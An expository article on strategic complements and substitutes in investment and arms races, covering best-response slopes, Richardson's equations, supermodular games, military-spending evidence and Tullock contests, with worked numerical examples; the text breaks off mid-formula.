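# Strategic complementarity in investment races: how rivals' spending changes the return on one's own

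## What it means for a rival's spending to raise the return on one's own

In an investment race, firms spend on research, factories or other capacity while their rivals do the same, and each firm's profit depends on its rivals' budgets as well as its own. The budgets are strategic complements if more spending by one firm makes an extra dollar of spending more worthwhile to the others, and strategic substitutes if it makes that dollar less worthwhile. The terms come from Bulow, Geanakoplos and Klemperer's *Multimarket Oligopoly* (1985), an article about firms whose actions in one market affect their profits in another. Other economists later used the terms to study unemployment, arms races and war.

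When investments are strategic complements, a firm that raises its budget gives its rivals a reason to raise theirs, and these increases can reinforce one another. When they are strategic substitutes, rivals respond to the increase by cutting back. A rival's spending can also cost a firm a great deal of money without giving it any reason to change its own budget, a case that everyday discussion of races tends to overlook.

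### From profit to the best response

Suppose there are two firms, one spending x and its rival spending y, and the first firm's profit after paying for x is Π(x, y). The firm's marginal return is the extra profit from spending one more dollar, which is the derivative of Π with respect to x, written Πx. The firm gains by spending more as long as its marginal return is positive, and it stops where that return reaches zero. For a given y, this level of spending is the firm's best response, R(y). Economists also call R the firm's reaction function.

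The cross-partial derivative, Πxy, is how much the firm's marginal return changes when the rival spends slightly more. The budgets are strategic complements if it is positive and strategic substitutes if it is negative. Bulow and colleagues define the terms this way, asking whether more aggressive play by one firm raises or lowers its competitors' marginal profitability, rather than their total profit. Earlier studies had looked at the total profits of potential entrants and had always concluded that established firms would build excess capacity. Bulow and colleagues looked instead at the marginal profits of established competitors and found that firms whose choices are complements will underinvest in fixed costs for strategic reasons.

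The slope of the best response follows in two lines. At the best response the marginal return is zero, whatever the rival spends:

Πx(R(y), y) = 0

Now let y rise a little. The rival's extra dollar moves the firm's marginal return by Πxy. The firm's own adjustment moves it by Πxx · R′(y), where Πxx is the second derivative of profit in own spending. The two movements have to cancel, or the marginal return would no longer be zero, so

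R′(y) = −Πxy / Πxx

At a maximum Πxx is negative, since each further dollar earns less than the one before. The slope therefore has the same sign as the cross-partial. Its size also depends on the denominator, so a firm whose returns fall off steeply will respond to a rival only slightly, even if the cross-partial is large. A firm that has hit a ceiling on its cash or supplies will not respond at all, even though its marginal return has risen. *Strategic Commitment in Two-Stage Games*, a set of Princeton University lecture notes with the same derivation, points out that the property need not be mutual. One firm may raise its budget when its rival spends more, while the rival cuts its budget when the first firm spends more.

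Whether firms' investment budgets are complements depends on how the money turns into profit, so it has to be worked out case by case. The same is true of prices and quantities. In the familiar textbook cases prices are complements and quantities are substitutes, but Bulow and colleagues showed that either can be of either type. Prices are complements when demand is linear, and quantities are complements when demand has a constant elasticity.

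The sign also depends on what counts as "more". Neary (2026), in *When are complements and substitutes dual?*, points out that swapping the names of one player's actions in a game with two players and two actions turns complements into substitutes. If each firm's spending raises the other's, it also lowers the other's *restraint*, and both descriptions are correct. With three firms that all affect one another, relabelling cannot turn every pair from complements into substitutes, because in at least one pair both firms or neither will have new labels. Vives and Vravosinos (2024), in their survey *Strategic complementarity in games*, add that a researcher free to choose the ordering after seeing the outcome could present most games as games of complements, which would predict very little. For investment, the natural ordering for every firm is by dollars spent.

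### A worked example

Suppose that a firm's profit, in billions of dollars, is

Π = x(10 + s·y) − x² − d·y

The number s measures how the rival's spending affects the value of the firm's own spending, and d is the damage that each dollar of rival spending does regardless of what the firm does. Such examples usually use the product x·y. In *Information Design with Elicitation and Strategic Coordination* (2023), for instance, a term of the same form makes every player's best response linear, and the sign of its coefficient determines whether the players' actions are complements or substitutes.

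The marginal return is 10 + s·y − 2x. The cross-partial is s and the second derivative in own spending is −2, so by the formula the best response has slope s/2. Setting the marginal return to zero gives the whole line:

R(y) = 5 + (s/2)·y

If the two firms are identical, each spends the same amount x in equilibrium, so x = 5 + (s/2)·x, which gives x = 10/(2 − s). Each firm then earns a profit of x² − d·x.

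| s | Best response | Each firm spends | Profit of each if d = 0 | Profit of each if d = 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 (complements) | 5 + y/2 | 10 | 100 | 60 |
| 0 (neither) | 5 | 5 | 25 | 5 |
| −1 (substitutes) | 5 − y/2 | 3.3 | 11.1 | −2.2 |

If the rival adds 2 to its budget from any of these positions, the firm raises its own by 1 when s = 1, leaves it unchanged when s = 0, and cuts it by 1 when s = −1.

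The damage d appears in the last column of the table but not in the best response. A firm suffers the same damage whether it spends 0, 5 or 10, so the damage cancels when the firm compares budgets. In the bottom row with d = 4, each firm loses 2.2 but has no better choice, because it would lose 13.3 if it spent nothing while its rival kept spending 3.3.

### Harm from a rival

An extra dollar of rival spending changes the firm's total profit by s·x − d and its marginal return by s. These two effects need not have the same sign. With s = 1 and d = 12, each equal firm spends 10, and an extra dollar from the rival costs the firm 2 dollars while raising its marginal return by 1. Each firm then loses 20 in all, yet each has good reason to raise its spending when its rival does. With s = 0, the same loss would give the firm no reason to change its spending.

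Two lines of work formally separate the effect of others' actions on a player's payoff from their effect on his marginal return. *Coordinating Coordination Failures in Keynesian Models* (Cooper and John, 1988) represents each effect with its own derivative. *Cooperation and conflict, strategic complements and substitutes* (Heifetz, 2012) sorts games by two attributes. The first is whether every player would always prefer the others to do less (conflict) or more (cooperation). The second is whether a player wants to do more when the others do more. All four combinations occur. In the search model that *Supermodularity* (Yildiz, 2024) uses as an illustration, each person's effort to find a match is more productive the harder others search, so each welcomes the others' effort and has reason to search harder. When several people pay for something they all enjoy, each may welcome the others' contributions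 and reduce his own.

A rival's investment affects a firm's profit in two main ways, which economists call business stealing and spillovers. Business stealing is profit that one firm gains by taking it from another. A spillover is knowledge from one firm's research that lowers another firm's costs or improves its products. (Cooper and John use "spillovers" more widely, for any effect of one player's action on another's payoff.) Business stealing lowers the firm's profit and spillovers raise it, but neither determines the sign of the cross-partial. If a rival's new product takes customers whom the firm would have lost anyway, the loss belongs in d. If the product takes customers whom the firm's own next dollar would have won, it lowers s. If the firm could win back the customers it lost by spending, the product raises s.

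*Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three AI laboratories that choose what share of their computing power to put into research. A laboratory that arrives earlier has better odds of winning a commercial prize. In the model's main scenario, the race is very fast and very harmful to its participants, even though a small change by one has no effect on the others' best choice. Business stealing supplies most of the reason for haste: with it, the laboratories put 50 percent of their computing into research, and without it they would put in 0.33 percent. When one laboratory slows slightly, the other two also slow if the prize is worth more than three times what each laboratory stands to have without it, and speed up if it is worth less. In the main scenario the ratio is exactly three, so they do neither. That result depends on the choice of numbers, and a larger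 slowdown by one laboratory does make the others slow somewhat.

### Why a table in which both firms "must" spend proves little

When each firm can only spend or hold back, Neary tests for complements with a difference of differences. The firms' spending decisions are complements if a firm's gain from spending when its rival spends, minus its gain from spending when the rival holds back, is positive. People often explain a race with a prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player does better by spending whatever the other does, although both would be better off if neither spent. A race can fit that description without passing the test, so the dilemma doesn't prove that the firms drive each other on.

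Baliga and Sjöström (2009), in *Conflict Games with Payoff Uncertainty*, study a table of payoffs for two hostile countries in which a rival's action can raise or lower the return on one's own. In a version with firms instead of countries and numbers filled in, each firm gets 0 if neither spends and loses 2 if both do. A firm that spends alone gets 2. The three rows below differ only in how much a firm loses if it holds back while its rival spends.

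| Loss from holding back while the rival spends | Gain from spending if the rival holds back | Gain from spending if the rival spends | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 4 | +2 (complements) |
| 4 | 2 | 2 | 0 (neither) |
| 3 | 2 | 1 | −1 (substitutes) |

Every row is a prisoner's dilemma in which both firms spend, though both would be better off if neither did. An observer who sees only that both firms spent cannot tell which row they are in. Even in the top row, the rival's spending does not cause the firm's, because the firm would have spent anyway. The complementarity there would show only if the firm could choose how much to spend, because the higher return would then lead it to spend more.

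A laboratory experiment closely resembles the middle row. In *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026), players choose between safe and unsafe development in each round. Choosing "unsafe" earns a player 2.4 against a safe rival and 2 against an unsafe one, while choosing "safe" earns 1 and 0.6. The gain from being unsafe is 1.4 in both cases, so the rival's choice does not change the incentive within a round. Two unsafe players each earn more in a round than two safe ones, so the game becomes a dilemma only over the whole race, when unsafe players run a growing risk of losing everything they have earned.

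The same thing can happen when budgets vary continuously. *The elementary economics of social dilemmas* (Eaton 2004) describes a social dilemma as essentially a prisoner's dilemma with a continuous range of choices. The worked example has one at s = 0 and d = 4. Each firm spends 5 no matter what the other does, and earns 5. If both could commit to spending 3, each would earn 9. They overspend only because neither counts the damage it does to the other.

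*Arms Races and Negotiations* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2004) models an arms race in which almost every player would most like neither side to acquire new weapons, but prefers to acquire them if he expects the other side to. There is only a small probability that a player would arm regardless. Most players' decisions therefore depend on what they expect the rival to do, and reassurance could stop them from arming. In the prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, reassurance is worthless because a firm would spend even if it were certain that its rival would hold back. Asking a firm that says it "must" invest what it would do if its rivals stopped helps distinguish the two cases.

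### Complementary inputs inside one firm

The word "complements" has an older use that concerns a single firm's inputs and doesn't involve a rival. Capital and labour are complements in production if more of one makes the other more productive. A firm with such inputs that has to pay higher wages will use less capital as well as less labour, a standard result found in lecture slides from MIT. Chips and power equipment are plausibly complements in this sense in a data centre.

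Both ideas appear in the theory of supermodular games, where each player's marginal return rises or stays the same when others do more. Vives and Vravosinos give two conditions for games in which each player makes several choices at once. The first is that a player's own choices do not lower the marginal return on one another. The second, which is the only strategic condition, is that a rival's choices do not lower the marginal return on any of the player's choices.

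Complementary inputs within a single firm can lead it to spend as much as it would in a race. Suppose a firm with no rival buys two inputs, x and z, and earns 10x + x·z − x² − z². It earns the most by spending 6.7 on x and 3.3 on z, a total of 10. Without the x·z term, it would spend 5. These totals match those in the worked example with s = 1 and s = 0, so a large budget, or one that doubles once a new input becomes useful, is not evidence of strategic complementarity.

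### A shared cause

Budgets that rise together can also be mistaken for evidence that a rival's spending raises the return on one's own. If a number A, standing for demand, replaces the 10 in the worked example, the best response becomes (A + s·y)/2 and equal firms each spend A/(2 − s). Suppose demand rises from 10 to 14 for both firms. With s = 0, each firm's spending rises from 5 to 7, although neither responds to the other. With s = −1, each firm's spending rises from 3.3 to 4.7, even though, at any given level of demand, each would spend less if its rival spent more.

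A rival's spending moves a firm *along* its best-response line, while a change in demand *shifts* the line. A new technology, cheaper credit or a wave of optimism would shift every firm's line at once. Firms' budgets can therefore move together whether their investments are complements, substitutes or unrelated. It is hard to tell from data whether firms are responding to one another or to a shared cause, a difficulty known as the reflection problem.

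A change that affects only one firm is far more informative. Suppose A rises to 14 for the first firm and stays at 10 for the second. With s = 0, the first firm's budget rises from 5 to 7 and the second's stays at 5. With s = −1, the first rises from 3.3 to 6 and the second falls from 3.3 to 2. With s = 1, both rise from 10, the first to 12.7 and the second to 11.3, even though the second firm's own market hasn't changed. If the second firm had kept its budget at 10, the first firm's would have risen only to 12.

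## How responses build into a spiral, and when the spiral stops

In the worked example with s = 1, the two budgets settled because each response was half the size of the increase that prompted it. With steeper responses, they might never have settled. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British physicist, worked out the boundary between these two outcomes in his study of arms races. He began the study while serving in an ambulance unit during the First World War, but few scholars noticed it until his posthumous book on the subject came out in 1960.

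### Richardson's arms race

Two countries hold arms x and y. Richardson described how fast each total changes over time:

dx/dt = k·y − a·x + g

dy/dt = l·x − b·y + h

In the first equation, k·y is the country's reaction to its rival's arms. Richardson called the term −a·x fatigue. The more arms a country already has, the more their expense holds back further buildup. The constant g is a grievance, which leads the country to arm even against an unarmed rival. The letters l, b and h have the same meanings for the second country.

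Arms stop changing when both right-hand sides are zero, which gives

x = (g + k·y)/a and y = (h + l·x)/b

These are straight lines, like the best responses in the worked example, and their slopes are k/a and l/b. Suppose the second country adds one unit of arms. The first country's resting level rises by k/a, and that increase raises the second country's resting level by (k/a)·(l/b). If this product is below 1, each round of responses is smaller than the last and the race settles. The condition for stability is therefore

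a·b > k·l

With k = l = 0.5, a = b = 1 and g = h = 10, each country settles at 20. If each ignored the other, it would settle at 10, so half of what each holds is a response to its rival. If k and l are 1.2 instead, the condition fails. The two lines then cross only at −50, which is impossible for a stock of weapons. Two countries that started with nothing would each hold about 320 after ten units of time, and the rate at which they armed would still be rising. When k and l are 1, the lines are parallel and each country adds 10 per unit of time indefinitely.

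More participants make a race less stable. Smith (2020), in *The Influence of the Richardson Arms Race Model*, notes that three countries can be unstable together even if every pair of them would be stable alone. If each country has a = 1 and reacts to each rival with k = 0.6, a pair is stable because a round trip shrinks any increase to 0.36 of its size. If a third country with the same coefficients joins and all three hold one more unit, each wants 1.2 more because it is reacting to two rivals. The race then escalates without limit, even though no country has become more reactive.

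Real policies have sometimes resembled one of Richardson's lines. Smith recalls that before the First World War, Britain's policy was to have a fleet as large as the next two navies combined, which meant adding one ship for every ship that either of them added. Under this policy, such a race could settle only if the other two navies together added less than one ship in response to each new British ship.

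The main objection to the equations is that Richardson assumed the reactions and did not derive them from anyone's aims. He conceded as much, writing that they describe "what people would do if they did not stop to think". Nor did he settle what the letters stand for. The coefficient a could measure fatigue, but Smith points out that it could equally measure bureaucratic inertia, or the speed at which a country moves towards the level of arms it wants. On that last reading the first equation becomes

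dx/dt = a·(R(y) − x), where R(y) = (g + k·y)/a

The country closes the gap between its present arms and its best response, R, at speed a. This makes Richardson's model compatible with purposeful behaviour, but it does not explain why R should slope upwards.

*Rationalizability, Learning, and Equilibrium in Games with Strategic Complementarities* (Milgrom and Roberts, 1990) includes an arms-race example in which each country receives B(x − y) − C(x), where x is its own stock of arms, y is its rival's, B is the benefit of being ahead and C is the cost of arms. The paper assumes that B flattens out, so an extra weapon is worth more to a country that is behind than to one that is ahead. When a rival adds a weapon, the country falls further behind, which raises the return on its own next weapon.

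Suppose that B(z) = 20z − z²/2 and C(x) = x²/2. The best response is then 10 + y/2, the same line as in Richardson's stable case, and each country again ends up with 20. Each pays 200 for arms that cancel out, when both could have had the same balance without spending anything. The slope stays below 1 because each further weapon costs more than the last. If every weapon cost the same, a country would match each increase by its rival one for one.

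Milgrom and Roberts also extend the example to many periods, in which arms accumulate and wear out. The game is then supermodular if countries choose the stocks of arms they hold, but not if they choose how much to invest each period. A country that bought heavily last year needs to buy less this year to hold the same stock, so its purchases in different years are substitutes. The same would be true of a firm that builds capacity. It could respond to a rival's larger capacity with a burst of spending and then a lull, and its annual budgets would look erratic even if the two firms' capacities were strong complements.

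### How much a shock grows

For two firms whose best responses both have slope m, the size of the spiral follows from a short calculation. Write the lines as

x = A₁ + m·y and y = A₂ + m·x

Substituting the second into the first gives

x = (A₁ + m·A₂)/(1 − m²)

and the same formula holds for y with A₁ and A₂ exchanged. If a shock raises A₁ by 1 and leaves A₂ alone, the first firm's budget rises by 1/(1 − m²) and its rival's by m/(1 − m²). If the shock raises both by 1, each budget rises by (1 + m)/(1 − m²), which simplifies to 1/(1 − m).

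| Slope m | Shock of 1 to both: each firm | Shock of 1 to one firm: that firm | Shock of 1 to one firm: its rival |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.17 | 1.20 | 1.03 | 0.18 |
| 0.5 | 2.00 | 1.33 | 0.67 |
| 0.9 | 10.00 | 5.26 | 4.74 |
| −0.5 | 0.67 | 1.33 | −0.67 |

A slope of 0.17 produces hardly any spiral. A firm that decides to spend another billion dollars ends up spending 1.03 billion more, and its rival adds 0.18 billion. Even if good news reaches both firms, five-sixths of the increase is their direct reaction to the news, and only a sixth is their reaction to each other. At a slope of 0.5, each reaction accounts for half of the increase.

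When m is positive, the multiplier for a shared shock is always larger than the one for a shock to a single firm, and people who quote a single "multiplier" often don't say which they mean. In the last row of the table, where budgets are substitutes, a firm's own shock still grows by a third, just as it does when they are complements, because the rival cuts its spending and the firm responds by spending more. A firm that ends up spending more than it first planned was therefore not necessarily in a race. The evidence for a race is whether its rival also raised spending. If the slopes differ, the multiplier for the firm that receives the shock is 1/(1 − m₁·m₂). With one slope of 0.5 and one of −0.5, it is 0.8, so the responses shrink the shock.

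These totals include every round of responses. After a shared shock, three rounds bring the firms 94 percent of the way to these totals if the slope is 0.5, but only about a third of the way if it is 0.9. At the higher slope, conditions may well change before the remaining responses happen.

With many firms, the multiplier depends on whether each firm responds to its rivals' average spending or to their total. Vives (2007), in *Games of Strategic Complementarities*, derives the multiplier 1/(1 − r′) for a large number of players who each respond to the average of the others, where r′ is the slope of that response. If five firms respond to the average with a slope of 0.17, a shared shock grows by the same factor of 1.20 as before. If each firm instead adds $0.17 for every dollar spent by each of its four rivals, the slopes add up to 0.68 and the factor is 3.1.

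### Several places to stop

If responses are upward-sloping straight lines, as in Richardson's model, the race either settles at one point or grows without limit. Real best responses are curved, because a firm may ignore a small rival, respond strongly to a threatening one, and stop responding when it runs out of money. The theory of supermodular games covers such cases. Donald Topkis introduced it in 1979, and Xavier Vives and Milgrom and Roberts developed it in separate articles published in 1990.

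The theory replaces the cross-partial derivative with a condition called *increasing differences*. This is Neary's difference-of-differences test applied to any two budgets a firm might choose, except that the difference may also be zero. The condition covers small changes in spending as well as large steps, such as a factory that a firm either builds or does not.

Suppose every firm starts at the smallest budget it could choose, and each then moves to its best response. No budget can fall, since all are already at the minimum. In the next round every firm faces rivals who spend at least as much as before, so again no budget falls. The budgets rise until no firm wants to change its own, and this is the lowest equilibrium. If the firms start at their largest possible budgets, the budgets fall in the same way until they reach the highest equilibrium. Any other equilibrium lies between the two.

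Milgrom and Roberts proved that if firms learn from what their rivals have recently done, by almost any sensible method, their budgets eventually stay between the lowest equilibrium and the highest. If there is only one equilibrium, the firms reach it from any starting point, as the countries do in the arms-race example.

Identical firms whose budgets are complements must also spend equal amounts in equilibrium, a result that Vives and Vravosinos include in their survey. If one firm spent more, the low spender would face the bigger rival budget and so would want to spend at least as much as the high spender. A lasting gap in spending between two firms therefore means that they differ in some other way or that their budgets are not complements.

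Vives explains that there can be more than one equilibrium only if the best response is steeper than 1 somewhere. Suppose that each of two identical firms spends 20 dollars as long as its rival spends no more than 25. It adds 2 dollars for each dollar its rival spends between 25 and 40, then stays at 50. There are three equilibria, in which both firms spend 20, 30 or 50. The equilibrium at 30 is unstable. If both firms move up to 31, their responses take them to 32, 34, 38, 46 and finally 50, and if they move down to 29, they fall back to 20.

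Now suppose that better prospects lead each firm to spend more by the same amount, whatever its rival does. If that amount is 5, two firms that began at 20 move to 25. If it rises to 6, the lower equilibrium disappears, and the firms go to 26, then 28, 32, 40 and 56, where they stop. The sixth dollar raises each budget by 31, but removing it lowers each budget only to 55. The firms would return to the lower equilibrium only if their prospects worsened so much that each wanted to spend over 10 less than at the start. Firms can therefore go on spending heavily long after the cause of the increase has gone.

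Milgrom and Roberts also show that all the firms do best at the lowest equilibrium if each firm's profit falls when its rivals spend more, and at the highest if it rises. Firms that steal business from one another would thus be better off at 20 than at 50, although none has a reason to cut back alone. Smith reports a similar argument by Dagobert Brito and Michael Intriligator, who held that military technologies with increasing returns can produce several equilibria, and that arms control might then move countries from a high one to a low one.

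The theorems show which way the lowest and highest equilibria move when something raises marginal returns, but not how far they move or which equilibrium firms will reach. In some games the lowest equilibrium is the smallest possible budget and the highest is the largest possible one, and Milgrom and Roberts acknowledge that their result is then of little help. The proofs also assume that every player has a largest feasible choice, so spending cannot rise without limit. Richardson's runaway race depends on responses that never flatten, whereas a firm with limited cash and supplies would jump to a higher level of spending and stay there.

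### Fear of a committed rival

The firms in these examples know one another's best responses, but a spiral can also start because rivals do not. In Baliga and Sjöström's model, two countries decide simultaneously whether to build new weapons, and most countries would prefer that nobody arm. If neither builds, each gets 0. A country that builds pays a cost c, and it gains μ if the other has not built. A country that holds back while the other builds loses d. The gain from building is therefore d − c if the rival builds and μ − c if it does not. Since d is larger than μ, the decisions are complements.

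Each country knows its own cost but not its rival's. All possible costs are below d, so any country would build if it were certain that its rival was building. A committed armer, whose cost is below μ, would build whatever its rival did. The question is how much damage a small chance of meeting a committed armer can do.

Take d = 10 and μ = 0.4, and let every cost between 0 and 8 be equally likely. Only 5 percent of countries are then committed. A country that puts the chance of its rival building at p will build if its own cost is below

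(1 − p)·μ + p·d

If countries see a 5 percent chance that a rival will build new weapons, those with costs up to 0.88 build, and these make up 11 percent of the total. But the rival can reason the same way, so the chance of facing new weapons is 11 percent. At that chance, 18 percent of countries build, and the share keeps rising through 27, 37, 50, 65 and 82 percent until everyone builds. This is the only equilibrium, even though 95 percent of countries would have liked both sides to hold back. Each percentage point added to the expected chance that a rival builds raises the share of countries that build by 1.2 points, so the responses keep growing for the same reason as they do in Richardson's race with a slope of 1.2.

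Baliga and Sjöström give a general condition for this unravelling. Let F(c) be the chance that a country's cost is c or less. If

F(c)·d ≥ c for every possible c

then any chance of a committed armer, however small, makes the arms race certain. Evenly spread costs satisfy the condition. It fails when countries that can arm cheaply are rare, because there are then too few of them to frighten the next group. If F(c) = (c/8)² and μ is such that 5 percent are still committed, the process stops once 12 percent of countries build. (A race in which everyone builds is also an equilibrium in that case, but it is no longer the only one.) The unravelling also depends on doubt about both sides. If one country's cost becomes public and is not very low, both countries can usually hold back.

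Talk might seem useless here because it requires no spending and binds nobody. Whatever a country plans to do, it wants its rival to hold back and would say anything to achieve that. Under the most natural scheme, countries with low costs call themselves hawks and the rest call themselves doves. Baliga and Sjöström prove that an arms race still follows with certainty.

In the scheme that works, countries with the very lowest costs, including all the committed armers, say they are doves but build anyway. Countries with slightly higher costs say they are hawks, and all the others sincerely say they are doves. If both countries say "hawk", both hold back, because each has revealed that it is not committed to building. If one says "hawk" and the other "dove", both build. If both say "dove", the sincere doves hold back and the lowest-cost countries build.

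A country in the middle group has a reason to call itself a hawk, because it cares most about matching its rival, and after a hawkish message it knows what the rival will do. Its honesty helps the others by stopping the spread of fear. Fear spread from the countries with the lowest costs to those with the next lowest, and so on upwards, but the countries that would have passed it on no longer call themselves doves. The small remaining chance that a self-declared dove is an impostor isn't enough to make a sincere dove build.

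In the example with evenly spread costs, the chance that neither country builds rises from zero to 44 percent with such talk. If only one country in 300 is committed to arming, the chance is 77 percent, and it approaches certainty as committed armers become rarer. The talk also exposes sincere doves to deception. With 5 percent committed, an impostor arms against a trusting rival 24 percent of the time, and Baliga and Sjöström show that no form of talk can keep the peace without some risk of this. They count Hitler among the impostors because he agreed in 1935 to limit the German fleet to 35 percent of the British one, with no intention of keeping to the limit. Countries can also ignore what they hear, and then the race goes ahead as before.

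The same reasoning applies to two firms that would each rather hold back but are unsure whether the other will, provided that each firm's best response to its rival's spending is to spend too. The model assumes this, but the assumption can fail even for weapons. *The Strategy and Technology of Conflict* (Baliga and Sjöström, 2019) starts from bargaining between two sides and finds that their choices are strategic complements only when the losses from conflict are small and the advantage of moving first is large. Otherwise the choices are strategic substitutes, and toughness on one side makes the other back down.

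### Tests on military spending

Richardson tested his equations on the military budgets of the two European alliances from 1908 to 1914. The budgets grew exponentially, which he took as support for the equations. But Smith points out that domestic pressures, such as a powerful arms industry, could produce the same growth, and so could a shared response to a third country (the reflection problem again).

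The largest estimate of a military multiplier comes from *Military Expenditure* (Collier and Hoeffler, 2002). The paper compared the share of national income that countries spent on their armed forces in five-year periods from 1960 to 1999, using 563 observations and controlling for wars, the risk of rebellion, income, population and democracy. When neighbours spent one percentage point more of their income on the military, a country spent 0.603 points more of its own, with a standard error of 0.11. Treating this figure as the slope m gives a multiplier of 1/(1 − 0.603), or 2.52.

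Collier and Hoeffler say that an initial increase in one country's military spending more than doubles in both countries, but their formula applies to a shock that hits both neighbours at once, such as a war between them. With the same slope, an increase that starts in one country grows to only 1.57 times its initial size and raises the neighbour's spending by 0.95 times that initial amount. Even these figures assume that the estimated slope is causal, which it may not be. Neighbours share dangers that the control variables miss, and Collier and Hoeffler accept that governments may be copying their neighbours rather than fearing them. In the later version, *Unintended Consequences* (2007), they again find that neighbours' spending is an important influence. They also find that development aid fuels regional arms races, although their 2002 paper found no effect of aid on military budgets.

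If fear of an enemy drives the response, hostile countries' spending should matter more than that of other neighbours. Dunne, Perlo-Freeman and Smith (2009) tested this in *Determining Military Expenditures*, using annual data for 1988 to 2003. Among 103 countries outside the main Cold War alliances, 10 percent more spending by all the countries that affected a nation's security went with a rise of about 1.2 percent in the share of its income spent on the military. Spending by the hostile countries among them had almost no additional effect. In the full sample of 136 countries, the estimate for hostile countries' spending was 0.0076, so a doubling of that spending went with a rise of only about half a percent in the share, and the estimate was not statistically significant.

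Countries vary widely around this average. Dunne and colleagues estimated the response to rivals separately for each of 35 countries. The estimate was significantly positive for 8 countries and significantly negative for 5, while the other 22 estimates could have been due to chance. An earlier study of theirs, using different spending data, had found a clear positive effect of rivals' budgets. Dunne and colleagues suggest that countries in the same region copy one another or respond to the same threats, which would explain why regional spending matters and rivals' spending adds so little.

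Studies that follow one pair of countries over time have not settled the matter either. According to Smith, most surveys of these studies, including Dunne and Smith's *The Econometrics of Military Arms Races* (2007), have found limited evidence of stable equations like Richardson's. Even the Cold War race between the superpowers gives ambiguous results. India and Pakistan fit the theory best, with military budgets that followed a stable pattern of action and reaction from 1962 to 1997. The pattern seems to have broken down after 1997, at about the time both became nuclear powers. Even before then, it may not have been a race. Dunne and colleagues note a finding by the political scientist Ido Oren that the apparent arms race disappears in an analysis based on the level of hostility between the two countries.

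## Contests for a fixed prize

Richardson assumed that each side's response slopes upwards, whereas contest theory derives the slope from a rule for how spending affects the chance of winning. A contest is a game in which players spend to raise their chance of winning a prize, or their share of it, and cannot recover what they spend. Economists use contests to study lobbying, lawsuits, election campaigns and rivalry in research.

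The rule they use most comes from the economist Gordon Tullock, who published it in 1980. It works like a lottery in which every dollar buys one ticket. If a firm spends x and its rival spends y, the firm wins the prize V with probability x/(x + y), and it pays x whether it wins or not. Its expected profit is

Π = V·x/(x + y) − x

The marginal return is

Πx = V·y/(x + y)² − 1

and the cross-partial derivative is

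Πxy = V(x − y)/(x + y)³

A small increase in a rival's spending raises the marginal return on a firm's own spending if the firm outspends the rival, lowers it if the rival outspends the firm, and leaves it unchanged if they spend the same. This is because a dollar changes the odds most when the contest is close. For a firm that spends $25 competing for a $100 prize, the next dollar adds 78 cents to its expected winnings if the rival spends $9, a dollar if the rival spends $25, and 89 cents if the rival spends $49.

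Setting the marginal return to zero gives the best response:

R(y) = √(V·y) − y

A firm whose rival spends V or more does best to spend nothing. For a prize of 100, the responses are as follows.

| Rival spends | Best response | Chance of winning | Expected profit |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9 | 21 | 70% | 49 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
| 36 | 24 | 40% | 16 |
| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 100 | 0 | 0% | 0 |

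The firm's profit falls with each row of the table as its rival's spending grows. The firm spends more to stay ahead while the rival is small, but cuts its spending once the rival is large.

Two equal firms settle at 25 each, the level of rival spending at which a firm's best response peaks. Together they spend half the prize, and each has the same even chance of winning as if both had spent 5. An extra dollar from the rival would cost the firm a dollar of expected profit but would not change its best response. The main scenario in Gan's model of AI laboratories has the same property. A larger prize would still raise both budgets. If the prize V rises from 100 to 140, each firm's spending rises from 25 to 35. A firm whose rival stayed at 25 would still raise its own spending to 34.2, so almost the whole increase is a direct reaction to the prize.

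With more than two firms, y stands for the rivals' combined spending. A firm's budget is therefore a complement to its rivals' only if it outspends all of them together, which is rare when there are many firms. When four equal firms compete for a prize of 100, each spends 18.75, for a total of 75. If one of them adds a dollar, each of the others has reason to cut its own budget by 33 cents.

### Favourite and underdog

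Suppose that winning is worth 100 to the stronger firm and 50 to the weaker one. In equilibrium they spend 22.2 and 11.1, so the stronger firm wins two times in three. Each spends less than it would against an equal rival, when the stronger firm would spend 25 and the weaker 12.5. At this equilibrium, the stronger firm's best response has a slope of 0.5 and the weaker firm's has a slope of −0.25. If the stronger firm gets a reason to spend another dollar, its rival spends less in response, and the stronger firm therefore adds only 89 cents.

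The signs are opposite because the two firms' chances of winning always add up to one. If a rival's spending makes the first firm's dollar more effective, the first firm's spending must make the rival's dollar less effective. Kirkegaard (2024), in *Log-Supermodular Contests*, shows this formally: the two firms' cross-partials of the probability of winning cancel out. Two firms that compete for a fixed prize can therefore never both treat their budgets as complements, and neither can set off a spiral in which each pushes the other's spending up. Karagözoğlu, Keskin and Sağlam (2024), in *Submodularity and supermodularity in contest games*, change the setup so that both players' choices are complements, or both are substitutes. They do this by allowing draws, by letting the players' efforts jointly produce the prize, or by making one player's costs depend on the other's effort.

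The signs also determine what a firm gains by committing to a budget before its rival chooses. In *Strategic Behavior in Contests*, Dixit (1987) analysed two unequal players, calling the one more likely to win the favourite and the other the underdog. He found that a favourite who moves first commits to more than it would spend in a simultaneous contest, while an underdog who moves first commits to less. The outcomes for the firms with prizes of 100 and 50 are as follows:

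| Who commits first | Favourite spends | Underdog spends | Favourite's profit | Underdog's profit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither | 22.2 | 11.1 | 44.4 | 5.6 |
| Favourite | 50 | 0 | 50 | 0 |
| Underdog | 18.75 | 6.25 | 56.25 | 6.25 |

The favourite overcommits when it moves first because the underdog will answer a bigger budget with a smaller one, and here a budget of 50 drives the underdog out. When the underdog moves first, it holds back because the favourite will then spend less too. Both firms earn the most when the underdog moves first. They also waste the least, 25 in total, compared with 33.3 when they move at the same time and 50 when the favourite moves first.

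Between two equal firms the slope is zero, so neither gains by committing to a budget. Possajennikov (2009), in *Commitment in symmetric contests*, proves that commitment does not help a player in a broad class of contests between two equal players, but does help when there are more than two. This is consistent with the four-firm case, where the other three would spend less if one firm committed to a larger budget.

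In a laboratory test reported in *Favorites and Underdogs*, Shogren and Baik (1992) found that favourites who moved first did overcommit and that underdogs often chose their best response. The players' spending used up significantly more of the prize than it would have in the equilibrium with simultaneous moves.

### When the gap in spending matters

Tullock's rule depends on the ratio of the two budgets, so 2 dollars against 1 gives the same odds as 200 against 100. Hirshleifer (1989), in *Conflict and rent-seeking success functions*, proposed a rule that depends on the difference instead. The firm's chance of winning is

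p = 1/(1 + exp[k(y − x)])

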